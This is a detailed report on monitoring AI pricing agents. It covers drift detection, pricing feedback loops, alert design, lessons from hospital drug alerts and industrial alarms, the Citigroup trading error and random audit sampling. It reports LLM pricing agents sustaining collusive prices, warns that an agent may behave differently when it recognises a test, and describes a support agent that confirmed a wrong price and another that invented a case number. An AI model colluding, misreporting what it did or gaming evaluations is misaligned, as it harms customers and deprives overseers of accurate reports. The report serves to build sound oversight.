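The standard deviation measures how much the product's daily price changes usually vary. If it is 2% for kettles and the average change is zero, an 8% cut has a z of −4. Even if price changes followed a bell curve, about 13 of the 200,000 changes a day would be at least this extreme by chance. Real prices have more large jumps than a bell curve predicts, so the number would be higher.

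### Slow drift

In a slow drift, each action is only slightly wrong, but the errors are in the same direction. Zillow Offers, the house-buying business of the American property website Zillow, is an expensive example. Zillow based its offers on a model's forecast of what each house would sell for some months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. That November it announced it would close the business, and told shareholders it had written down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive.

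Paying a few per cent too much for one house is within the normal error of a forecast, and the loss becomes certain only when the house sells. Zillow was therefore buying houses faster than it was finding out whether its forecasts were right. It could learn this sooner by re-estimating the value of its unsold houses each week and comparing the results with the original forecasts. Zillow's chief executive blamed forecast errors that were more volatile than the company had expected, so steady drift was not the only problem.

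A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they cross a threshold. Suppose the retailer forecasts its daily profit margin on kitchen goods and records how far the actual margin falls short, in percentage points. A check that looks at one day at a time raises an alert at 2 points. The CUSUM uses this rule:

today's sum = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's sum + today's shortfall − 0.5)

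| Day | Shortfall | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

No single day comes near 2 points, but the CUSUM raises an alert on day 9 with a threshold of 3. The sum was last at zero on day 2, so reviewers can start looking for a cause around day 3.

The 0.5 is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. Engineers usually set it at half the shift they want to detect, and here that shift is one point. A steady shortfall of *d* points takes about 3 ÷ (*d* − 0.5) days to cross the threshold, which is about six days for a one-point shortfall and two days for a two-point shortfall. A shortfall below half a point may never cross it. A smaller allowance or a lower threshold would detect more drift but raise more false alarms.

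The retailer needs a separate chart for each category, because a gain on strawberries could hide a loss on kettles. If it runs 200 charts and each gives a false alarm once in 500 days, it will get one every two and a half days. It also has to keep the forecast independent of the agent. If software recalculates the forecast every week from the agent's own results, the forecast will fall along with the margin and the shortfall will disappear.

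### A feedback loop between two sellers

In a feedback loop, each agent responds sensibly to the other, but their combined behavior goes wrong. In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Eisen (2011) reported in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies from $1,730,045.91.

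The new copies belonged to two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* (2011) quotes the pattern Eisen found by watching them. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. After *n* rounds, the price was:

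starting price × 1.268ⁿ

The prices doubled about every 2.9 rounds (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.268). Each seller's rule made sense on its own. A seller who is slightly cheaper than the only rival should win the sale, and a seller who doesn't have the book might charge more to cover the cost of buying a copy. The prices grew exponentially because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If it had been less than 1, both prices would have fallen towards zero.

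When Eisen's laboratory found the listing, bordeebook's copy cost about $2.2 million. After ten more rounds of repricing, it cost $23,698,655.93. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, somebody at profnath then noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's price automatically fell to $134.97.

The price would have reached a cap of three times its starting value after ln 3 ÷ ln 1.268, or about 4.6 rounds, on the fifth day. It would have reached a cap of ten times its starting value after about 9.7 rounds, on the tenth day. The loop's starting price is unknown, but if bordeebook's price started at $134.97, it took about 51 rounds to peak, and even the looser cap would have stopped the loop roughly six weeks earlier.

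The sellers were lucky to reprice only once a day. If they had repriced four times a day, as the retailer does, the same climb would have taken 13 days, and at once a minute, less than an hour. But the retailer's hard limit of 25% on daily changes would have blocked the first round.

A slower loop is harder to spot. If the kettle's price rose by 1% a round, it would gain about 4% a day, well within the daily soft limit, and would take nearly four days to pass the soft ceiling of £58. Software can find such a loop sooner by looking for prices that keep growing at a constant rate while staying at a constant ratio to a rival's. An AI agent may not use fixed multipliers, so its loops could be less regular. The retailer can test for those by holding its own price still for a few rounds. If the rival's price stops moving too, the agents were probably reacting to each other's prices.

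Repricing programs are common on Amazon's marketplace, and *Institutional AI* (2026) infers that a substantial part of the competition there is between bots. GovAI's *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes identifiers that would let other parties recognize when they are dealing with an agent. With these, the retailer would know which rivals to watch for loops.

### When every price looks normal

Suppose the retailer and two rivals all sell the kettle for £50, although they would charge £44 if they competed hard. The retailer's price is steady, above cost, below the ceiling and the same as its rivals', but every customer pays £6 too much. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers have made no agreement and each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts.

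Researchers measure such prices against two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge. A common index uses the average profits at these prices:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 when sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist.

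Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs could reach high prices without instructions to do so. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how valuable each possible price is in each situation and updates the estimate after every round:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

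Here α is the weight on new evidence and δ is the weight on future profit. With a high δ, a program can learn that undercutting a rival raises profit now but reduces it by more later. The programs couldn't communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance, yet they consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to the old level. Collusion weakened with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four.

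The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At the retailer's four rounds a day, even 100,000 rounds would take 68 years. However, the programs started to raise prices much earlier, and they would settle sooner in a market with more rounds a day.

Language models remove most of this delay. Fish and her co-authors put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 rounds, which would take the retailer 75 days, and told them in plain language to maximise long-run profit. The agents reached prices above the competitive level. The wording of their instructions had a large effect. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the instructions stressed profitability, but were lower when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profitability. The average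 price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

Competing retailers may use different models, which could make coordination harder. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using the cheapest models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. Sellers in GPT-only markets earned no more than competitive profits, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. A retailer that monitored only profits could mistake this for healthy competition.

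Mixing the models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek because they priced a few cents below it. An agent can therefore keep prices high across a market without earning its owner an unusual profit.

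Other experiments have produced conflicting results about what stops agents from keeping prices high. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired an agent that valued future profit with one told to maximise only immediate profit, and found that such differences can make high prices harder to sustain. Fish and her colleagues told both agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, and prices hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that an agent with a mild preference for early profit still has a reason to avoid a price war, whereas an agent told to ignore the future doesn't. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning in the instructions reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them.

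All of these results come from simulated markets, where every seller offers one product and costs never change. Lee cites research on older pricing software in a real market. Margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted the software, but not after only one did.

Checking prices one at a time can't reveal tacit collusion because the same £50 could result from hard competition or from none. The difference lies in how sellers would respond to a price cut, and if nobody cuts prices, the records contain little evidence of this. High prices aren't proof either because, as Calvano and his colleagues point out, a program that has failed to learn may also charge too much.

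The retailer has to look at many prices together and gather some of the evidence by experiment. It could compare margins in categories where rivals use repricing software with margins in similar categories where they don't. It could also impose a 5% cut on a random set of products for one day, then let its agent price freely and track how prices change. If rivals cut their prices too, and all the prices then gradually return to the old level, the pattern resembles the punishments in the Q-learning experiment. Lee and Park suggest testing an agent with hypothetical moves by competitors, which carries no commercial risk, but they warn that an agent may behave differently if it recognises the test.

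### Choosing a method of detection

None of the available methods finds every kind of error, and their weaknesses differ enough to make a combination worthwhile.

| Method | Works best for | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Known errors, such as a price below cost | Errors that nobody expected | Keeping the rules up to date |
| Statistical tests | Unusual prices, drift and loops | Errors already present in past data | False alarms |
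| AI models that read the records | Errors of context, such as matching the wrong product | Errors in data that both models trust | Running the model and checking its alerts |
| Complaints, refunds and unusual orders | Unexpected errors that customers notice | Harm that customers can't see | Damage done before anyone reacts |

Fixed rules should come first because they take little compute and their results are easy to explain. Statistical tests need a reliable history of an agent's actions, so they are weakest just after the retailer introduces a new agent, which is when the retailer most needs them.

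### AI models as monitors

An AI monitor can read the parts of a record that can't be checked with rules and statistics, such as product descriptions, supplier emails and the agent's own notes. It might detect that the agent compared a large kettle with a small one, even though nobody wrote a rule about kettle sizes.

It is hard to establish how much a monitor misses. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions, but outsiders can't judge how well the monitors work overall from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones reach a person, since later filters can discard them. If a monitor flagged 90 of 100 errors and a filter wrongly discarded 20 of those, reviewers would see only 70.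 A retailer that tests its own monitor should count the errors that reach a reviewer.

False alarms are a problem even at a low rate. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic first measured for its automated reviewer, the retailer would get more false alarms each day than the 600 alerts its team can review. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who operate it.

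It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Lee lists prices of $0.05 to $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) for text read by the cheapest models from four companies. If each record took 2,000 tokens, reading all 200,000 would cost $20 to $400 a day. A large retailer could afford that, but using a more capable model or giving the monitor a product's full history with each price would cost more. The retailer could save money by sending the monitor only best-sellers, new products and changes flagged as unusual by a statistical test.

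A monitor that sees only what the agent saw will share some of its mistakes. If both read the same outdated price for a competitor's product, the agent's decision will look reasonable to the monitor. The monitor therefore needs some independent data, such as a fresh copy of the competitor's page.

A monitor also cannot rely on an agent's reasoning alone to detect tacit collusion. In Lee and Park's experiments, the collusive Claude models wrote openly about cooperating, so a monitor could have spotted them. But GPT-5 described its reactions to rivals more accurately than any other model and still kept prices above the competitive level. The retailer would still have to test the prices themselves, because an accurate explanation doesn't guarantee a harmless price.

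### Complaints and other outside signals

Customers sometimes find an error before the retailer's software does. In July 2026 the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that the price of a subscription would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48, as Charlie Mitchell explains in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (2026). When the customer questioned the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price. After the news site SmartCompany reported the story, the company said it had shut the agent down immediately and sent the customer a correction.

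A fixed rule could have caught the typo, because the email implied that the price per roll would rise from about $1.38 to $2.90, when the real new price was about $1.45. The customer's question was also a clear warning, but it went to an agent that repeated the error instead of passing the question to a person. A company that lets an agent answer complaints can lose one of its best sources of information about errors.

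Charlie Mitchell writes that in April 2026, Facebook's AI support agent told a customer that it was referring his problem to a person and gave him a case number. The agent later admitted that it had invented the number and created no ticket.

The retailer can keep price complaints useful as a warning by counting them in a separate system from the one that answers them. Software could tag every message that mentions a price, group the messages by product and send a sample to people, including those the support agent has marked as resolved. The software should also compare the count with sales, since ten complaints about a product that sells 20 units a week are a stronger sign of a problem than ten about one that sells 5,000.

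Complaints are much better at revealing prices that are too high than prices that are too low. A customer who pays £65 for a £50 kettle may complain, but one who pays £30 probably won't. To catch prices that are too low, the retailer should watch for sudden surges in orders, especially large orders from new customers. Refunds come later than complaints or surges, but they can reveal that the price belonged to a different product from the one the customer received.

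None of this helps much with tacit collusion. If every shop sells the kettle for £50, customers have no lower price to compare it with and no reason to complain.

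## Designing alerts that people act on

At the retailer, the same eight people have to read the alerts from fixed rules, statistical tests, AI monitors and complaint counts. They can read 600 a day, and how many errors they find depends heavily on how many of those alerts are false.

### How many alerts are real

Alert precision is the share of alerts that point to a real error. It can be calculated from three numbers: the base rate, or the share of changes that are wrong (0.1% at the retailer); the detection rate, or the share of wrong changes that the software flags; and the false-alarm rate, or the share of correct changes that it flags.

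precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of errors and flags 2% of correct prices. Of the day's 200 wrong prices, it flags 190. But it also flags 3,996 of the 199,800 correct ones. The reviewers therefore face 4,186 alerts, of which 4.5% are real errors. If they pick 600 at random, they will find about 27 errors.

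A stricter detector catches 80% of errors and flags 0.2% of correct prices. It raises about 560 alerts, of which 160 are real, or 29%. The reviewers can read them all. The stricter detector misses 40 errors instead of 10, yet the reviewers find almost six times as many. (Both results assume that a reviewer recognises every error they look at, which is generous.)

Most alerts are false because correct prices outnumber wrong ones by 999 to 1. Raising the strict detector's detection rate from 80% to 100% would add 40 real alerts, while raising its false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.3% would add 200 false ones. At the current 80% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half of the alerts to be real.

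The formula also means that the detector's precision falls as a retailer's agent improves. If the agent makes 20 errors a day instead of 200, the strict detector raises 16 real alerts and still about 400 false ones, so its precision falls from 29% to 4% and the reviewers' work looks more pointless.

### Ranking alerts by confidence and harm

Most detectors can score each alert by how likely the price is to be wrong, so reviewers don't have to pick alerts at random. If the strict detector is the loose one with a higher cut-off, its 560 alerts are the 560 with the highest scores on the loose detector's list. Reviewers who start at the top of that list will read those first and find the same 160 errors. The other 3,626 alerts contain only 30 errors, so the last 40 alerts reviewers read that day will probably contain no errors.

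A score for confidence leaves out how much an error would cost. The retailer can include it by ranking alerts by expected loss:

expected loss = chance that the price is wrong × loss if it is wrong

An alert with a 10% chance of a £1,000 error has an expected loss of £100, so it should rank above one with a 90% chance of a £20 error, which has an expected loss of £18.

Suppose 20 of the day's errors are on the retailer's 2,500 best-sellers and cost £1,000 each if nobody corrects them that day. The other 180 cost £20 each. The best-sellers account for 10,000 price changes, on which the loose detector raises about 219 alerts, 19 of them real. The reviewers read all 219 first, then use their remaining 381 readings on the most suspicious changes to other products.

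| How the reviewers use 600 readings | Errors found | Daily loss from those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Loose detector, picked at random | 27 | £3,200 |
| Strict detector, all alerts read | 160 | £18,900 |
| Loose detector, ranked by expected loss | 124 | £21,100 |

The ranked list finds 36 fewer errors than the strict detector but catches £2,200 more in losses, so a manager who judged the team by the number of errors it found would reward the wrong method.

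The ranking is only as accurate as the scores, which the retailer can test against its own reviews. About 30% of the alerts that the software scores at 30% should turn out to be real. If only 5% do, the software is ranking false alarms above alerts that are more likely to be real.

### What doctors do with drug alerts

Hospitals have studied ignored alerts for years, because their prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact. Doctors can usually override the warning, so it works like a soft limit. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. This is the most recent pooled estimate, but the paper is a preprint and has not been peer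 reviewed. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and estimated a rate of 90%, even after hospitals had made adjustments that greatly cut the number of alerts.

A high override rate can mean that the alerts are poor or that people are dismissing alerts they should act on. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* looked back at 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the overrides were probably sound. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of the alerts.

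*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found nearly the opposite for warnings about drugs and kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 warnings. The researchers checked 289 of those overrides against medical records and judged only 29.4% appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care providers who overrode most often and rated 68.2% appropriate, which falls between the other two results. A hospital that used the override rate alone to decide which alerts to switch off could have removed the kidney warnings, which its doctors needed.

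Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found a working definition of alert fatigue in only one of 22 systematic reviews. They recommend measuring it as a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The retailer could do this by having a second reviewer recheck 50 dismissed alerts a month and tracking how many had flagged real errors.

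Medical alerts can have precision as low as the retailer's. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned a problem that someone was already dealing with.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways alerts could wear people down. One is overload, from the amount of work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. A team that suffers from desensitisation needs fewer repeats, even if the total number of alerts is manageable. In the kidney study, doctors who had triggered more than 20 of the warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. This pattern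 fits either explanation, and those doctors may also have had more patients for whom the warning was wrong.

Doctors accept alerts more often when the alerts contain something they don't already know. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 63% of warnings based on a patient's genes. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and the study's counts imply that they accepted 96% of the rest. A doctor whose patient has already taken the drug without trouble has a reason to ignore the warning. Similarly, a reviewer has a reason to ignore an alert about a discount if a manager approved the same one last week.

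Even an accepted alert may not prevent harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

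These override rates don't apply directly to the retailer, because doctors get alerts about their own decisions while treating patients, whereas a reviewer's job is to read alerts about someone else's decisions. But more than 95% of the loose detector's alerts are false, so reviewers, like doctors, will learn from daily experience that alerts are usually wrong.

### Alarm targets from industrial plants

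Industrial plants have tried to set the number of alarms in advance. Their main references are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, which draws on both, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By that definition, a message that requires no action belongs in a log.

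ABB, which makes control systems, lists the main targets in the EEMUA 191 guide, and the trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives the upper limit that the guide and the standard share.

| Situation | Target or threshold for one operator |
|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 alarm in ten minutes |
| Most an operator can manage over the long term | 12 new alarms an hour |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 alarms |
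| Alarm flood | Begins above 10 alarms in ten minutes, ends below 5 |
| Priorities | 5% high, 15% medium, the rest low |

According to *Chemical Engineering*, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, so they are informed judgements about what people can handle. A company adopting them should check them against the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

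Plants have found the targets hard to meet. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) measured 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. During normal running, about a third had fewer than one alarm per ten minutes, another quarter had one or two, and about 40% had more. Engineers also tend to set priorities too high. In a thesis analysing alarm data from industrial plants, Hills found that engineers assigned high priority five to six times as often as the standards allow.

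If the retailer's reviewers each work eight hours, 600 alerts a day come to about nine an hour for each person, within the limit of 12. The loose detector's 4,186 alerts would come to 65 an hour per reviewer, or 11 every ten minutes, which would meet the industrial definition of an alarm flood throughout the day.

The comparison has limits, because a plant operator has other work to do when an alarm sounds and may have only minutes to prevent an accident. Most pricing alerts can wait in a queue. The retailer should therefore apply the industrial rates to alerts that interrupt someone, and base the length of the queue on its reviewers' capacity. It will need a queue because the strict detector's 560 alerts arrive in four batches of about 140, just after each repricing round. With the industrial split of priorities, 600 alerts would be divided into 30 high, 90 medium and 480 low.

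### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading firm meant to sell US$58 million of European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened. A tool for building the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system, but entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the dollar amount. At roughly $7,700 a unit, this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

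The trader checked the order's value, but in a field that relied on a failed data feed. The system used −1 in place of the missing price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the right number. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without viewing the rest. The most useful warning, triggered by a soft limit of $100 million on the whole order, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing data, it showed no total, only a message that the system couldn't find one. The trader overrode the soft warnings.

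Of the 711 warnings, 65 came from only two hard limits, which capped the order in any one company at $2 billion and any one order at 200 million shares. Each breach produced its own line. These limits stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, so some orders presumably broke both. A final window then showed the total for the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's trading software rejected seven more orders and began to sell the other 284, worth $189 billion, in small portions scheduled over the day. Within six seconds it raised 284 information alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and eight minutes before they appeared it had handed over to a desk that mainly served outside clients. The person covering didn't escalate any of them. Meanwhile, the desk was answering clients' questions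 about a sudden fall in European markets and looking for the cause by phoning other trading desks and searching the newswires.

Automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders as the selling went on, and these suspensions produced further alerts. A second team monitored suspensions for signs of a disorderly market, but its software filtered out all but eight of 234 alerts. The team emailed about these eight at 09:31, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

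By then the trader had already found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report, expecting a position of plus $1.1 billion, and saw minus $800 million and falling. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 20 minutes before the email. In just under 14 minutes, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by more than 4%. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

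There had been signs that its alerts weren't working. In 2018 the software didn't rank alerts by size, so staff handled them one after another and saw an important one too late. The incident cost $2.7 million. In 2020 a trader closed a warning window that turned out to matter, and explained that traders often saw it. The same year, internal auditors reported that managers didn't monitor how traders overrode soft limits.

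A person made the input error and no AI agent was involved, but warnings about an agent's actions also have to get through windows, filters, inboxes and staff rotas. A single line reading "$444 billion, 4,440 times the limit" would have been harder to dismiss than 711 lines. It might still have failed, since the trader clicked past a window that showed $196 billion. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup added a hard $4 billion limit on whole orders, which its New York desk already had.

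The trader noticed the mistake because they knew what the position should have been. An agent's errors are harder to catch in this respect, because nobody at the retailer knows what 50,000 prices should be. The margin forecasts that the retailer uses to detect drift can partly make up for this if reviewers see them beside the day's results.

### Building a useful alert

Suppose the feed that supplies a rival's prices stops updating, and the agent goes on matching prices that are a day old. In the 08:00 round it cuts 340 kitchen products by 6% to 9%, and the detector flags each one. The retailer could show its reviewers 340 alerts, or it could show them this:

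| Part of the alert | Content |
|---|---|
| Priority | High |
| Problem | 340 kitchen prices cut by 6% to 9% at 08:00 |
| Likely cause | All 340 match one rival's feed, last updated 31 hours ago |
| Evidence | Old price, new price, rival's price and usual sales for each product |
| Estimated loss | £600 an hour |
| Action | Restore the old prices, or keep the new ones and give a reason |
| Deadline | 08:45 |
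| Recipient | J. Morris, kitchen goods; duty manager from 08:25 |

The software can find a common cause by checking what the flagged changes share, such as a data feed, a version of the agent or a supplier. If it finds none, it can still group alerts by category and time. The grouped alert should show the total and the largest changes, and let the reviewer open the full list, because the 340 changes may include an unrelated error. If the feed is still broken at the next round, the software should update the existing alert instead of raising another.

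An alert's priority should depend on the expected loss and how quickly it grows. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a comparison of two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, but only 34% at the other. This is weak evidence for the labels alone, because the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and acceptance would also be 100% if the software didn't let doctors continue otherwise. To keep too many alerts from becoming high priority, the retailer could fix their number at 30 a day and require anyone who wants to add a new kind to name an existing kind to downgrade.

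The evidence should appear beside the alert so that the reviewer doesn't have to open four other systems to judge it. The system also needs a rule for missing figures. Citigroup's order system let the trader continue even though it couldn't calculate the total. If the retailer's software can't work out the effect of a batch of prices, it should hold the batch until someone can.

The reviewer also needs to know what to do and by when. The retailer can set the deadline according to the loss it is willing to accept. If it is losing £600 an hour and will accept a loss of £400, the reviewer has 40 minutes, so an alert sent at 08:05 needs a decision by 08:45. If the reviewer keeps the agent's prices, the software should ask for a reason from a short list, such as a planned sale or a confirmed price at the rival. The options have to be specific, because O'Sullivan and colleagues report that researchers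 learned little about why doctors overrode from the most common reasons they gave, such as "Will monitor".

Each alert should go to one named person who is on duty and has the authority to act. When a message goes to a group, everyone may assume that somebody else will deal with it. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, nobody acted on emails that could have warned staff of a costly fault. If the named person hasn't responded halfway to the deadline, the alert should pass automatically to someone else. Citigroup's second team had to notice for themselves that nobody had responded, which took four hours. At the deadline, the publishing system can restore the last approved prices by itself.

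Finally, the retailer should regularly remove or repair alerts that nobody acts on. Once a month it could list every alert rule with the number of alerts it raised, the share that reviewers acted on and the share that identified real problems. It should start with rules like the one for blood thinners, which raises half of all alerts. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes Clickbusters, a ten-step programme at a large American health system. Staff examined an alert's record and the medical evidence, discussed improvements with the people affected, and tested each change before adopting it. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* cites a children's hospital that suppressed some interruptive interaction alerts and used patient data to filter others, reducing their number by 40%.

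Before removing a rule, someone should check a sample of the alerts that reviewers dismissed, because the kidney warnings would also have looked useless on such a list. The monthly check should also cover loosened thresholds. In March 2020 Citigroup raised its threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15%, because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident two years later.

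### Whether fewer alerts mean more misses

Raising fewer alerts can leave serious errors unflagged. The strict detector misses 40 errors a day, and one of them could be the most expensive of the year. Ray and colleagues warn that making drug alerts more specific could leave dangerous interactions without a warning. They add that if doctors override an alert because they underestimate the danger, stating the danger more clearly may help more than reducing the number of alerts.

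Reviewers also miss an error when they don't read the alert that flagged it. If they pick 600 of the loose detector's alerts at random each day, they miss 163 of the errors it flagged as well as the 10 it didn't, for a total of 173, compared with 40 with the strict detector. To find as many errors as they do with the strict detector, they would have to read about 3,500 of the loose detector's alerts a day, which would take 35 people who did nothing else.

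The reply depends on reading time being scarce. A retailer that could spare 42 reviewers could read every alert from the loose detector and find 30 more errors a day than with the strict one. The reply is also weaker for errors that could cause serious or permanent harm, where the retailer may accept a precision of 1% or require approval before the agent acts. And the 90% override rate in hospitals that had already cut their alerts suggests that a shorter list doesn't guarantee attention.

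The way a company reduces its alerts matters as much as how many it removes. Citigroup's filter removed 97% of the suspension alerts, and most of the evidence of how large the problem was went with them. Grouping the 234 alerts by trader would have shortened the list to one line and kept the total. The retailer should group alerts before it raises any threshold, and store the ones it suppresses. The 3,626 alerts below the strict cut-off contain 30 errors. If reviewers checked 100 of these alerts a day, they would find about six errors a week, enough to estimate within a month or so how many errors the higher threshold filters out.

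## Deciding how many actions to review

Reviewers who check the suppressed alerts can find at most 30 of the 40 errors that the strict detector misses each day. Neither detector flags the other ten, so reviewers can find those only by checking unflagged price changes.

### Why reading alerts is not enough

Reviewers find 160 errors in the strict detector's 560 daily alerts, so the retailer knows that the detector's alert precision is 29%. It can't calculate the detection rate from these alerts, because they don't include the errors that the detector missed.

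If the detector missed 40 errors, its detection rate is 80%. Now suppose a supplier's new file gives another 4,000 price changes the wrong pack size, and the detector has no rule for pack sizes. The detection rate falls below 4%, but the reviewers still read 560 alerts and find 160 errors, so a manager who sees only the alerts can't tell the two days apart.

Random checks of unflagged changes can reveal the difference, because every unflagged change is equally likely to be selected. Manufacturers use the same idea to test human inspectors. The standards body ASTM (2011), in a standard on sampling a stream of products, defines "checking inspection" as sampling items that a crew has already inspected in full, to find out how effective the crew was.

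Software should pick the changes to review, since reviewers would tend to choose ones that look interesting or easy. It should pick them at random rather than at regular intervals. If the retailer checked every 1,000th change and the agent always repriced its 50,000 products in the same order, reviewers would see the same 50 products in every round.

### What random checks can show

Let *p* be the share of unflagged changes that are wrong. The chance that one random check is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* checks are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that they contain at least one error is therefore:

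1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With the strict detector, 40 errors remain among about 199,440 unflagged changes, so *p* is about 0.02%. If reviewers check 200 of these changes at random each day, they have about a 4% chance of seeing an error on a given day and will see one about every 25 days on average.

Most days will therefore be clean even though 40 errors got through. To find out how much a clean run proves, the retailer can ask how high the error rate would have to be for such a run to be unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance, the equation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same equation for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The solution is close to a much simpler formula:

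highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and it works for samples larger than about 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when trials find no case of a suspected side effect. For the retailer it gives these limits, with 95% confidence:

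| Clean checks | Time at 200 a day | Error rate is below | Daily errors that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 day | 1.5% | About 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 15 days | 0.1% | About 200 |
| 15,000 | 75 days | 0.02% | About 40 |

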